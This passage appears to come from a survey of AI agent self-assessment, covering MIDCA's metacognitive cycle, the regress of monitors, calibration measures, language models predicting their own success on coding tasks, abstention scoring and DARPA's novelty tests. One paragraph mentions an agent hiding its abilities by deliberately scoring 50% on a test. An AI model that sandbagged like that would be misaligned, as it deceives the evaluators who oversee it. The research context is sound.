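The 2021 work adds that explanation, and Cox and colleagues call it their first complete implementation of the metacognitive cycle. Its agent tends a simulated garden, where it must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. In its action model, herbicide kills only the plant in the target square, but in the garden the spray also kills plants in neighbouring squares.

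Suppose the agent sprays an invasive plant and the native plant next to it dies. This is an ordinary discrepancy, which the agent tries to explain in its first cycle. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, that would explain the death, and the second cycle would have nothing to do. But no one else was around, so the agent finds no explanation. This violates the metacognitive expectation that a discrepancy should lead to an explanation.

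To explain why the explanation failed, the second cycle retrieves a general pattern from a library. This pattern applies when the agent has just sprayed, no other agent is nearby, and a native plant has died. It attributes the failure to incomplete knowledge of spraying, so the agent forms a goal to learn more about that action. Its one-step plan runs a learning program on examples from failed plans. If the plant north of the target died, the program learns that spraying also affects the square to the north, and MIDCA adds this effect to the action model.

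Cox and colleagues compared this agent with one that simply executed plans to remove every invasive plant. They ran two experiments of 2,000 trials each, with 1 to 20 goals per trial. The metacognitive agent achieved more goals in both. Its advantage was smaller when 60% of the plants were native than when 75% were, because fewer native plants stood next to invasive ones.

The comparison agent could not learn, and it could not reject harmful goals as the metacognitive agent could. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a wrong action model helps, but not that the agent needs a second cycle to correct it. An ordinary learner might update its model after every surprise without checking its own explanations. Cox and colleagues consider comparing the agent with such a learner problematic, because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as itself metacognitive. Their definition is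 reasonable, but it does not settle whether the second cycle is needed in practice.

Explanatory metacognition looks back at a failure, immediate metacognition controls reasoning while it is under way, and anticipatory metacognition predicts a failure of reasoning before it happens. For example, an agent that expects to be unable to achieve a goal might delegate it to another agent before trying to plan.

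All of this takes computing time. MIDCA runs the whole second cycle after every step of the first, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to spend that time on the task.

### The regress of monitors

The gardener's second cycle has its own planner, a library of explanations and a learning program, and any of these can fail. If the possibility of failure is a reason to monitor the first cycle, it is also a reason to monitor the second, then the second's monitor, and so on without end.

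This is a serious objection to the claim that monitoring makes reasoning reliable, but monitoring can still make reasoning more reliable. Suppose an agent's reasoning fails in 10% of tasks and a monitor misses one failure in five. The agent then fails without noticing in 2% of tasks. A second monitor that independently missed one in five of the remaining failures would reduce this to 0.4%. Each added layer catches fewer failures but still takes computing time and raises false alarms, so at some point another layer does more harm than good. Extra layers also help less if they share a fault, such as a corrupted memory.

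One reply is that the monitor can be much simpler than the reasoning it monitors. Anderson and colleagues expect it to be fast and lightweight, and their simple loop is little more than a counter, which has few ways to fail. But a simple monitor makes poor decisions, and this loop discarded good policies. The graded loop did better because it had more kinds of alarm, a decision tree and waiting periods, all of which designers can get wrong. The reply hardly applies to MIDCA, whose second cycle includes a general-purpose planner.

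Another reply is that a few general types of failure and response cover most problems, so the monitor needs much less knowledge than the reasoner. MIDCA can detect that an explanation is missing without understanding gardening. The monitor is less precise as a result, because a missing explanation is easier to detect than a wrong one, and some failures will fit none of the types. Anderson and colleagues have found the loop useful in dialogue programs, robot navigation and other systems, but these are their own examples rather than a count of how agents fail in practice.

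Designers can also fix the number of levels, as in MIDCA, which has two. This ends the regress, but nothing inside the agent then checks the top level. If the second cycle replaces a working planner with a worse one, a person may have to notice the mistake.

The last reply is that the monitor and the reasoner can be the same component, which Anderson and Oates's definition allows. Anderson and Perlis use a logic in which each inference takes one step of time, so the reasoner can look back at its earlier conclusions. If it believes both P and not-P at step i, it records a contradiction at step i + 1 and can stop relying on either, without needing a second level. ALFRED, a dialogue program by Perlis and colleagues, applies a similar idea to its own remedies. When one fails, it treats the failure as another anomaly and tries a different remedy, until it resolves the problem or chooses to ignore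 it.

This reply gives up the monitor's independence. It also works only for direct contradictions, so an inconsistency that the reasoner has not yet derived can remain hidden. In 2013 Perlis and colleagues were running experiments with ALFRED to compare an internal monitor, which has access to everything the program believes, with an external one, which receives only what the program explicitly shares.

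## Estimating the chance of success

A violated expectation, such as the rover's low fuel reading, shows that something has gone wrong but not how much it matters. An agent needs to estimate its chance of success to decide whether to accept a task, continue with it or ask for help. Researchers have built such estimates for robots from records of past runs and from simulation, while for language models they have mostly asked the model for its own estimate.

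### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail. An agent can be calibrated without discriminating, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical example, three robots each attempt ten deliveries and complete five. Robot A estimates a 50% chance of success for every delivery. Robot B estimates 90% for the five deliveries it will complete and 80% for the five it will fail. Robot C estimates 80% for five deliveries, of which it completes four, and 20% for the other five, of which it completes one.

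| Robot | Calibration error (0 is best) | Discrimination (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the estimates into ranges, often ten of equal width, and compare the average estimate in each range with the actual success rate. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of estimates in each range. For robot B it is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.45.

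The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

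Robot B's owner can learn from experience that "80%" means the delivery will fail, which makes the estimates very useful. Nobody can correct robot A's estimates this way, because they contain no information about which deliveries will fail. Robot A's owner can plan for five failures in ten but cannot decide which parcels to send by another route.

### Tracking a robot's assumptions

The dancing Nao robot relied on probabilities its researchers supplied. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues instead estimate the probability of success from the robot's past runs. Their method is based on the idea that a decision algorithm works well when its assumptions hold. It has five steps, shown here for a simulated robot that has to drive to its charger.

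1. List the assumptions. The robot has a mapper that turns pictures from an overhead camera into a map, a planner that finds a path, and a controller that drives the wheels. The mapper assumes, for example, that the pictures have little noise and that nothing except the robot is blue. The planner assumes that no other object moves, and the controller assumes that the robot drives straight.
2. Write the checkers. An alignment checker takes recent observations and returns a value for how well one assumption holds. Designers will overlook some assumptions, so they add a few progress checkers, such as the robot's average speed or the share of the distance it has covered.
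3. Record the results. At each moment the robot gathers the values into a list. It smooths the alignment values so that a single bad reading has less effect: the new value is 0.3 times the previous smoothed value plus 0.7 times the latest reading.
4. Find similar moments. The robot searches its past runs for the k moments whose lists are closest to the present one.
5. Compute the probability. For each past moment, the robot knows a ratio η, the time it still needed divided by the time its planner had predicted. It multiplies the planner's current prediction by η and adds the time already spent. Closer matches get more weight, and the chance of success is the total weight of the matches that predict an arrival before the deadline.

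Suppose the deadline is 220 seconds, the robot has been driving for 40, and the planner predicts 100 more. Three past moments match, with ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted arrival times are then 160, 190 and 290 seconds. The first two meet the deadline, so the estimated chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80%.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The charger robot made 41 runs in each of four mazes, while the researchers added camera noise or distortion and made the wheels pull to one side or turn at the wrong speed. Two mazes provided the past runs, and the other two were used for testing. Another simulated robot crossed a grid using a policy computed for a slightly different world. In the training cases, at most one feature of that world was wrong, and in the tests, two were. The third system, a real Sawyer robot arm, had 300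 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. It made 30 runs for training and 30 for testing, and the researchers altered the camera settings in 20 runs of each set.

In every maze, the charger robot took longer when its checkers detected more violations, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. All three systems gave clearly lower probabilities of success to runs that later failed, and distinguished them well from successful runs by halfway through the allotted time. The charger robot and the arm did this much earlier because their cameras showed the whole scene, whereas the grid robot sensed only its immediate surroundings. Alignment checkers were the more useful kind early in a run, when the robot had made too little progress to judge by.

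Alignment checkers also reacted faster than progress checkers to sudden changes. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, the charger robot's estimate fell at once if it used only alignment checkers. With only progress checkers, the estimate stayed high for a long time because the run had begun well.

Alignment checkers failed in two other tests. In one, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles, pulling to one side at least twice as strongly as in any of its past runs. The checkers detected the violation, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because the closest matches involved much milder faults. In the other, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected moving objects did not work, so the arm predicted success using alignment checkers alone. With progress checkers included,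 it predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

The method also takes a lot of programming. The charger robot's decision algorithms needed about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment needed more than 2,700. Designers can probably save some of this effort, because smaller sets of checkers discriminated nearly as well once the robot was 10% of the way through its task.

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that checking assumptions can work for more sophisticated agents, which may depend on a "staggeringly large" number of them. The amount of code for the charger robot supports this concern. Israelsen and colleagues also object that breaking an assumption may change the odds of success without determining the outcome. This is less of a problem for the version by Cao and colleagues, which uses past runs to estimate how much each pattern of violations changes the odds. An agent can also exploit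 a loophole in its objective without violating any assumption. Checkers would not detect this, just as expectations would not have revealed the blocked fire exit.

### Assessing the assessment

The damaged wheel suggests that a robot should also estimate how far to trust its own prediction. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a model that does this. The original assessment predicts success if it puts the probability above 50% and failure otherwise. The meta-assessment then estimates the probability that this prediction is correct, from four quantities:

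- the average distance to the closest past moments, which is large when the situation is unfamiliar;
- the probability the original assessment gave to its own prediction;
- the time spent so far as a share of the predicted total;
- the share of the task the robot has completed.

The researchers trained the model on data that the original assessment had not used, and compared it with two simpler remedies. One gave the extra data to the original assessment. The other, Platt calibration, fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted probabilities into more accurate ones.

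| Method | AUROC, charger robot | ECE, charger robot | AUROC, arm | ECE, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 0.916 | 0.092 | 0.774 | 0.244 |
| Original with extra data | 0.985 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.171 |
| Original with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.007 | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Meta-assessment | 0.939 | 0.007 | 0.948 | 0.026 |

Platt calibration almost eliminated the calibration error but barely changed discrimination, because it keeps the estimates in the same order. It could therefore correct robot B's estimates but would not help robot A.

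The meta-assessment has better figures on both measures, but they are not directly comparable with the original assessment's, though Cao and colleagues present them as an improvement. The AUROC of 0.774 describes how well the arm's original assessment separated successful runs from failed ones, while 0.948 describes how well the meta-assessment separated correct predictions from wrong ones. A robot could be poor at predicting success but good at recognising which of its predictions are wrong. For a direct comparison, the researchers would have to convert the meta-assessment's output into a chance of success, by keeping it when the original prediction is success and subtracting it from 1 when the prediction is failure. They leave the question of how to combine the two levels to future work.

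The more secure finding is that the original assessment's confidence was a poor guide to its reliability. Used alone, it separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.567 for the charger robot and 0.574 for the arm. The other three quantities supplied most of the information. The figures for the arm are less certain than they would be with 13,844 independent samples, because the samples are moments within runs, probably the 60 runs of the earlier experiment.

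### Factorized machine self-confidence

Israelsen and colleagues take another approach, in which the agent uses its own model of the task to work out what is likely to happen. They call it factorized machine self-confidence, because it splits the agent's confidence into five factors:

- Alignment with the user's intent: has the agent turned its instructions into the right objective?
- Model and data validity: do the agent's predictions match what it observes?
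- Solver quality: is the policy good enough, given the model?
- Expected outcome: are the likely results acceptable?
- Historical performance: what do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest?

Separating the factors helps locate a problem. In the main example, a delivery vehicle must cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. In one network, the vehicle followed the best possible policy for its model, but in 10,000 simulated runs the pursuer caught it slightly more often than it arrived. Its confidence in the outcome was therefore low, even though its solver was perfect. A different starting point or an easier standard might have helped, but better planning would not.

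Detailed methods of computation exist so far only for solver quality and expected outcome. To assess solver quality, the agent compares the rewards its policy would collect with those of a reference solver, and uses a learned model to extend the comparison to new tasks.

For the expected outcome, the agent simulates its policy many times and records a result z for each run, such as the number of minutes left before the deadline. An evaluator chooses z*, the worst acceptable result. The agent then computes two averages over all runs, where p(z) is the share of runs with result z:

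U = Σ p(z)(z − z*), over results better than z*

L = Σ p(z)(z* − z), over results worse than z*

U measures how far the agent exceeds the standard and L how far it falls short. The outcome assessment combines them:

I = (U − L) / (U + L)

It ranges from −1, when every result falls short of the standard, to 1, when every result exceeds it. The full formula raises U and L to a power k, which makes the scale steeper or flatter. The version here uses k = 1.

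In one of the paper's examples, the agent is equally likely to get a result of 25 or −5. Suppose these are minutes before the deadline, so that −5 means five minutes late, and let z* be 0. Then U = 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, L = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and I = 10/15, or about 0.67. If another customer wants the parcel at least 20 minutes early, z* rises to 20, U falls to 2.5, L rises to 12.5, and I becomes about −0.67, although the vehicle and its policy are the same.

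This vehicle has only a 50% chance of arriving on time, so its assessment of 0.67 is not a 67% chance of success. Another vehicle with a 95% chance of arriving 2 minutes early and a 5% chance of arriving 7.6 minutes late would also score 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest replacing U and L with the probabilities of meeting and missing the standard when only success or failure matters. The first vehicle would then score 0 and the second 0.9.

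The planner already computes a value for the agent's policy, but reporting that value would not show how likely the agent is to succeed, because it is an average that mixes gains with losses. The first vehicle arrives 10 minutes early on average, the same as a vehicle that always arrives exactly 10 minutes early, but a customer with a strict deadline would much prefer the reliable one.

A more serious weakness is that the simulated runs depend on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the rover's model underestimates fuel use, the rover could simulate 10,000 successful trips, report complete confidence, and then run out of fuel. The factor for model validity should detect this error, but it is one of the three factors without a detailed computation. Assumption-alignment tracking learns from real runs, so it can correct a planner that is always too optimistic, but unlike simulation it needs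 many such runs, including failures. Cao and colleagues suggest integrating the two methods.

### Asking a language model

A language model has no list of checkers and usually no simulator, but it can state a probability when asked. According to Kaddour and colleagues' summary, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. That finding concerned single answers from models that are now several generations old, whereas an agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, any of which can fail.

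*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) begins with short tasks. Models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve a problem before giving an estimate.

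They then gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. After each action, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as a model became familiar with the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail at the end of the work than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

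Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on harder software tasks and had a separate agent built on the same model make the estimates. In one version, they asked that agent to look for bugs in the finished repair instead of asking whether it was correct. The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
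|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' optimism. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own repairs 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and both were too optimistic in every case.

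The estimates fell as the work progressed, but by about as much for successful tasks as for failed ones. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, the study's only underestimate of the real success rate. Over the same period its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so the lower estimates were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Barkan and colleagues had seen the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models. They asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the partial record. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

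Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but more than doubled the price per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Platt calibration of the ordinary estimates reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, while the search for bugs left it at 0.30. But GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would resemble robot A's, accurate on average but of little use for choosing between tasks. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones. If this difference holds up, the search adds information about which repairs failed, but with only 100 tasks it was not statistically significant.

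A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs, the models agreed less often, but 38% of their shared predictions were right.

None of these studies tested a model released after February 2026, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect calibration to improve automatically as models become more capable.

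### Turning down work and saying "I don't know"

An overconfident agent does the most damage when failure carries a penalty. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one Python problem. A model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline at no cost. It had access to the results of its earlier contracts. They chose the problems so that each model could solve about half, so accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

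Over 512 such series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious, and so made more use of its existing ability to distinguish the problems it could solve, but that ability had not improved. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after repeated failures.

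The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so their poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates. This suggests that better estimates would lead to better choices without separate training in when to decline.

However, better estimates would also make a malicious agent more effective. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more dangerous. Similarly, an agent that wants to hide its abilities by scoring exactly 50% on a test must know which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues think an overconfident model would miss its target by enough for evaluators to notice.

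The contracts measure whether models decline tasks, which may differ from whether they decline factual questions they cannot answer. In both cases, the best choice depends on the scoring. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guess has only a 1% chance of being right. By this argument, developers who train or select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

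The proposed remedy is to deduct c points for a wrong answer and still give zero for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, as in the contracts, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, it should be more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

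One objection is that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but not the ability to tell when it should. GPT-4.1 faced a clear penalty and kept accepting contracts it could not fulfil. But this only partly counts against the proposal, because nobody had trained GPT-4.1 under that penalty, and the scoring would have most of its effect during training.

Choosing the penalty is also hard. It should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is little in a pub quiz but can be fatal when the question is about a dose of medicine. A model that has learned a single penalty will therefore be too cautious in some settings and not cautious enough in others. Testers could avoid this by stating the penalty with each question, but they would still have to decide how to rank a model that abstains from everything. With a penalty of 1, that model scores zero, which beats a model that attempts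 every question and gets 45% right. Whether it should rank higher depends on what people want the model for.

### Training the estimate directly

A penalty rewards a model only for being on the right side of a threshold, so it makes no distinction between a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training that rewards the estimate itself. At every step of a task, the agent states its confidence c, between 0 and 1, that it will eventually succeed. After the attempt ends, each step receives the reward

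1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The agent controls only the last term, which is smallest when c = p, so the best policy is to report the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, which did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. In the first experiment, it learned from recordings of its own earlier attempts. Before training, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58, so its confidence was close to useless. Training raised it to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. The choice of scoring rule made little difference. In WebShop, six rules gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training without a reward for good estimates reached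 only 0.56.

Some of this improvement may come from the agent simply becoming less confident over time, which would predict failure fairly well because a step late in a long attempt is more likely to belong to a failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld and 0.80 in WebShop, which was better than the trained agent in the first two. After a statistical correction for both quantities, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was near chance, so the training did teach the agent more than to lower its confidence over time.

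Another experiment trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its task success did not fall. To exclude the effect of counting steps, the study also measured discrimination in the first three steps alone. The AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent that had learned only to write its confidence in the right format.

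Even this improvement came mainly from the agent recognising difficult tasks. When it attempted the same task several times, its confidence was much less informative about which attempts would succeed. Such an agent could turn down a hard task at the start, but it would have more trouble noticing that an attempt at a manageable task was going wrong.

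## Detecting conditions that nobody anticipated

Researchers want agents to assess themselves mainly so that the agents can cope with situations nobody foresaw. But an agent computes its expectations from an action model, which can include only what its designers foresaw. Estimates of success have a similar weakness because they are based on past runs, which contain only problems the robot has already had, or on simulated runs, which contain only problems the simulator includes. An agent may therefore assess itself least accurately in unforeseen situations, where it most needs self-assessment.

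How serious an event is depends on whether the model already allows for it, whether it is unexpected but easy for the agent to describe, or whether the agent has no term for it at all.

### Variation, surprises and things without a name

Designers foresee some variation and write it into the model. If the model allows a rover's move to use 0.9 to 1.1 units of fuel and the move uses 1.05, a range check correctly raises no alarm. It does raise one when consumption leaves that range.

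Suppose a rock rolls onto the road to beacon B. The action model doesn't include rockfalls, but it includes the fact "road clear", which is now false. Immediate expectations detect this if driving is the next action, and regression expectations detect it earlier. Informed expectations miss it because none of the rover's actions cleared the road. The rover can describe the problem and replan without knowing anything about rockfalls.

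Finally, suppose fine dust gets into the wheel bearings of a rover that has no variable for dust or bearings, so no form of expectation can include either. The dust makes the wheels harder to turn, which raises fuel use to 1.3 units per move and triggers an alarm from the range check on fuel. The rover can then detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the cause. If the dust had settled on something the rover never measures or depends on, it would have detected nothing.

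In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues define something as novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. A mass spectrometer may therefore be novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it. They call the agent's repertoire of representations a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture. The repertoire can include images as well as symbols, so an agent may recognise that an object looks unfamiliar without having a name for it. But Goel and colleagues concede that designers must anticipate novelties to some extent to give the agent its first categories.

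An agent can sometimes handle a novelty without noticing it. In one example, a self-driving car with no knowledge of ferries reaches a closed bridge. If the detour leads straight onto a ferry, the car can cross the river by following the road. But if there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to work out what a ferry is.

### Changes that the plan never touches

An agent's checks may miss even a fact that the agent can describe. Suppose the rover is carrying a soil sample in a box, and the lid comes open on the way to beacon B. The rover has a sensor and a variable for the lid, but no action in its plan involves the lid, and the user asked only for lit beacons.

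Let x be the fact that the lid is shut. The informed expectation starts from the empty set and gains only facts that the agent's actions make true:

infᵢ ⊆ add(a₁) ∪ … ∪ add(aᵢ)

The regression expectation starts from the goals and gains only the preconditions of the remaining actions:

regᵢ ⊆ G ∪ pre(aᵢ₊₁) ∪ … ∪ pre(aₙ)

Since x is in none of these sets, neither expectation can include it, and neither can Goldilocks expectations, which combine the two. The rover therefore passes every check and lights the beacon, but loses the sample.

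State expectations would detect the open lid because they start from the whole initial state, but they would also raise an alarm over irrelevant mud. The designer could instead add "lid shut" to the goals, which would protect the sample but requires the designer to anticipate that the lid might be open.

Even an agent that checks state expectations can miss a change in how the world works. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a maze in which lava destroys the agent, so the agent takes a longer route around it. The researchers then make the lava harmless. If the lava looks the same as before, every fact in the state matches the prediction, and the agent can keep taking the long route forever. In the opposite test, harmless lava becomes deadly, and an agent on the short route may have no evidence of the change until the lava destroys it.

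Cox's 2014 project report classifies both problems as types of anomaly. A surprise is an event for which the agent had no expectation but, in hindsight, should have had one. A missed opportunity involves neither an expectation nor an event, so the agent has nothing to compare and can recognise it only afterwards. The harmless lava is a missed opportunity, which the agent can discover by comparing predictions with observations only if it sometimes tries the lava.

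### Watching for a change in the statistics

An agent can also detect trouble without modelling its cause, by checking whether its observations still follow their usual pattern. Cox, Oates and colleagues developed such a method for MIDCA, the architecture with two reasoning cycles, in *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance* (2012).

The motivating example is a search-and-rescue robot with a program that finds people in camera images. The program was trained in a clear laboratory, but the building is full of smoke. The robot may have no way to represent smoke, and nobody is there to point out the people it has missed. But for every image, the program computes a margin, which is related to its confidence in its answer. If smoke makes the images harder to classify, the margins change, and the robot can detect that change without knowing the right answers. In earlier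 work, Oates and two other researchers found that when a program trained on DVD reviews began to receive electronics reviews, its accuracy and margins fell together.

To detect such changes, the agent divides the possible values into intervals and compares how often values fall into each one. Let P be the distribution during a period known to be normal and P′ the distribution in a recent window. Up to a constant factor, the A-distance is

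d(P, P′) = max |P(A) − P′(A)|

where the maximum is over all the intervals A. The agent reports an anomaly when the distance exceeds a threshold ε. For example, if a gauge used to read between 0 and 10 in 70% of cases and now does so in 40%, the difference for that interval is 0.3. The method makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution or about the kind of change.

A planning agent works with facts rather than numbers, so Cox and colleagues count the facts of each type. In a parcel-delivery world, the vector [3 2 2 1 0] means three trucks at locations, two aeroplanes at airports, two parcels at locations, one parcel in a truck and none in an aeroplane. The agent updates the vector after each action and tracks the distribution of each count separately.

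To test the method, the researchers removed one action from a planning world and mixed the resulting plans into one stretch of a long series of normal plans. In the delivery world, they removed the unloading of aeroplanes, as if the airport workers had gone on strike. In a world of toy blocks, they removed taking one block off another. They varied where the stretch occurred and what share of its plans came from the altered world.

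With a suitable threshold, the method detected a persistent change almost every time, with few false alarms. High thresholds missed changes that affected only some of the plans. Low thresholds caught more of these but raised more false alarms when nothing had changed. An alarm anywhere in the abnormal stretch counted as a success. In the blocks world, that stretch was 98 plans long and abnormal plans averaged 5.4 actions, so an alarm could come about 500 actions late and still count. That delay may be short enough for noticing a strike but too long for saving a vehicle at a fence.

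The method can detect a problem without a term for its cause, as long as it has a term for some effect. It counts facts without distinguishing what they refer to, so it would miss a strike at one airport if the overall pattern of counts stayed the same. An alarm is also only a rough guide to the cause. In the delivery tests, the number of parcels in aeroplanes changed most often, which fits the missing action, but the number in trucks changed too.

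An agent can sometimes respond to an anomaly without knowing its cause. A robot vacuum cleaner may perform worse because the floor is newly waxed or because a wheel bearing has broken, and learning a new way to move could help in either case. Other systems investigate the cause further. *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas* (Paisner, Perlis and Cox) extends the A-distance work with a neural network, which MIDCA uses to group similar anomalies. HYDRA, described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), searches for changes to its own model that would make it competent again. This search can presumably find only changes that can be expressed in the model's language.

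MIDCA combines statistical detection with explicit knowledge. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014) tested the combination in the block world with the arsonist. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that looked for the arsonist scored 584 points, compared with 367 for one that only put out the fires. However, the researchers had given the agents an action for putting out fires and the highest-scoring one an explanation involving arsonists. The fires were unexpected, but the agent could describe them, so the result is weak evidence about events that nobody anticipated.

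### DARPA's tests with hidden novelties

In most experiments on self-assessment, the people who build the agent also choose what goes wrong. DARPA tried to remove this weakness in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelties as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world.

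In the project that Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introduction to open-world AI*, ten teams built agents and six other teams invented novelties, which they kept secret from the builders. The novelties fell into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. In chess, a new relation might be that rooks and bishops swap starting positions, and a new event might be that captured pieces return after a delay. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one.

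In each trial, the agent did a series of normal tasks until, without warning, the evaluators introduced a novelty that lasted for the rest of the trial. They measured how often the agent detected it, how long that took, and how often the agent raised an alarm too early. They measured recovery mainly by comparison with a baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty:

NRP = (agent's performance after the novelty) / (baseline's performance before it)

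A novelty reaction performance (NRP) above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent recovered. If the agent won 80% of its games before the change and 60% after, while the baseline won 50% before, its NRP would be 1.2 even though its win rate had fallen by a quarter.

Scores that infer detection from results can reward agents that detected nothing. In the scheme in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent receives half a point if it leaves the target standing but loses no friendly forces within the time limit. The scheme treats this as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and aborted the mission, but an agent that was too timid to attack would receive the same half point. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures detection more directly by counting the steps between when a novelty first becomes observable and when the alarm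 is raised. It also tests for false alarms in the unchanged training environment.

### Monopoly with secret rule changes

One of the programme's domains was the board game Monopoly. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an independent evaluation of their agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. The agent played trials of 100 games against three simple opponents, and the evaluators changed the game at some point in each trial. The agent's builders knew only the broad categories of change, which included attributes (such as altered rents), representation (such as properties in new positions) and classes (such as new kinds of property or action).

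The agent recorded the values it expected, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and compared them with what it observed. It used the updated values to look one step ahead and judge each possible move.

| Hidden change | Trials with correct detection (easy / medium / hard) | Games won after the change (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
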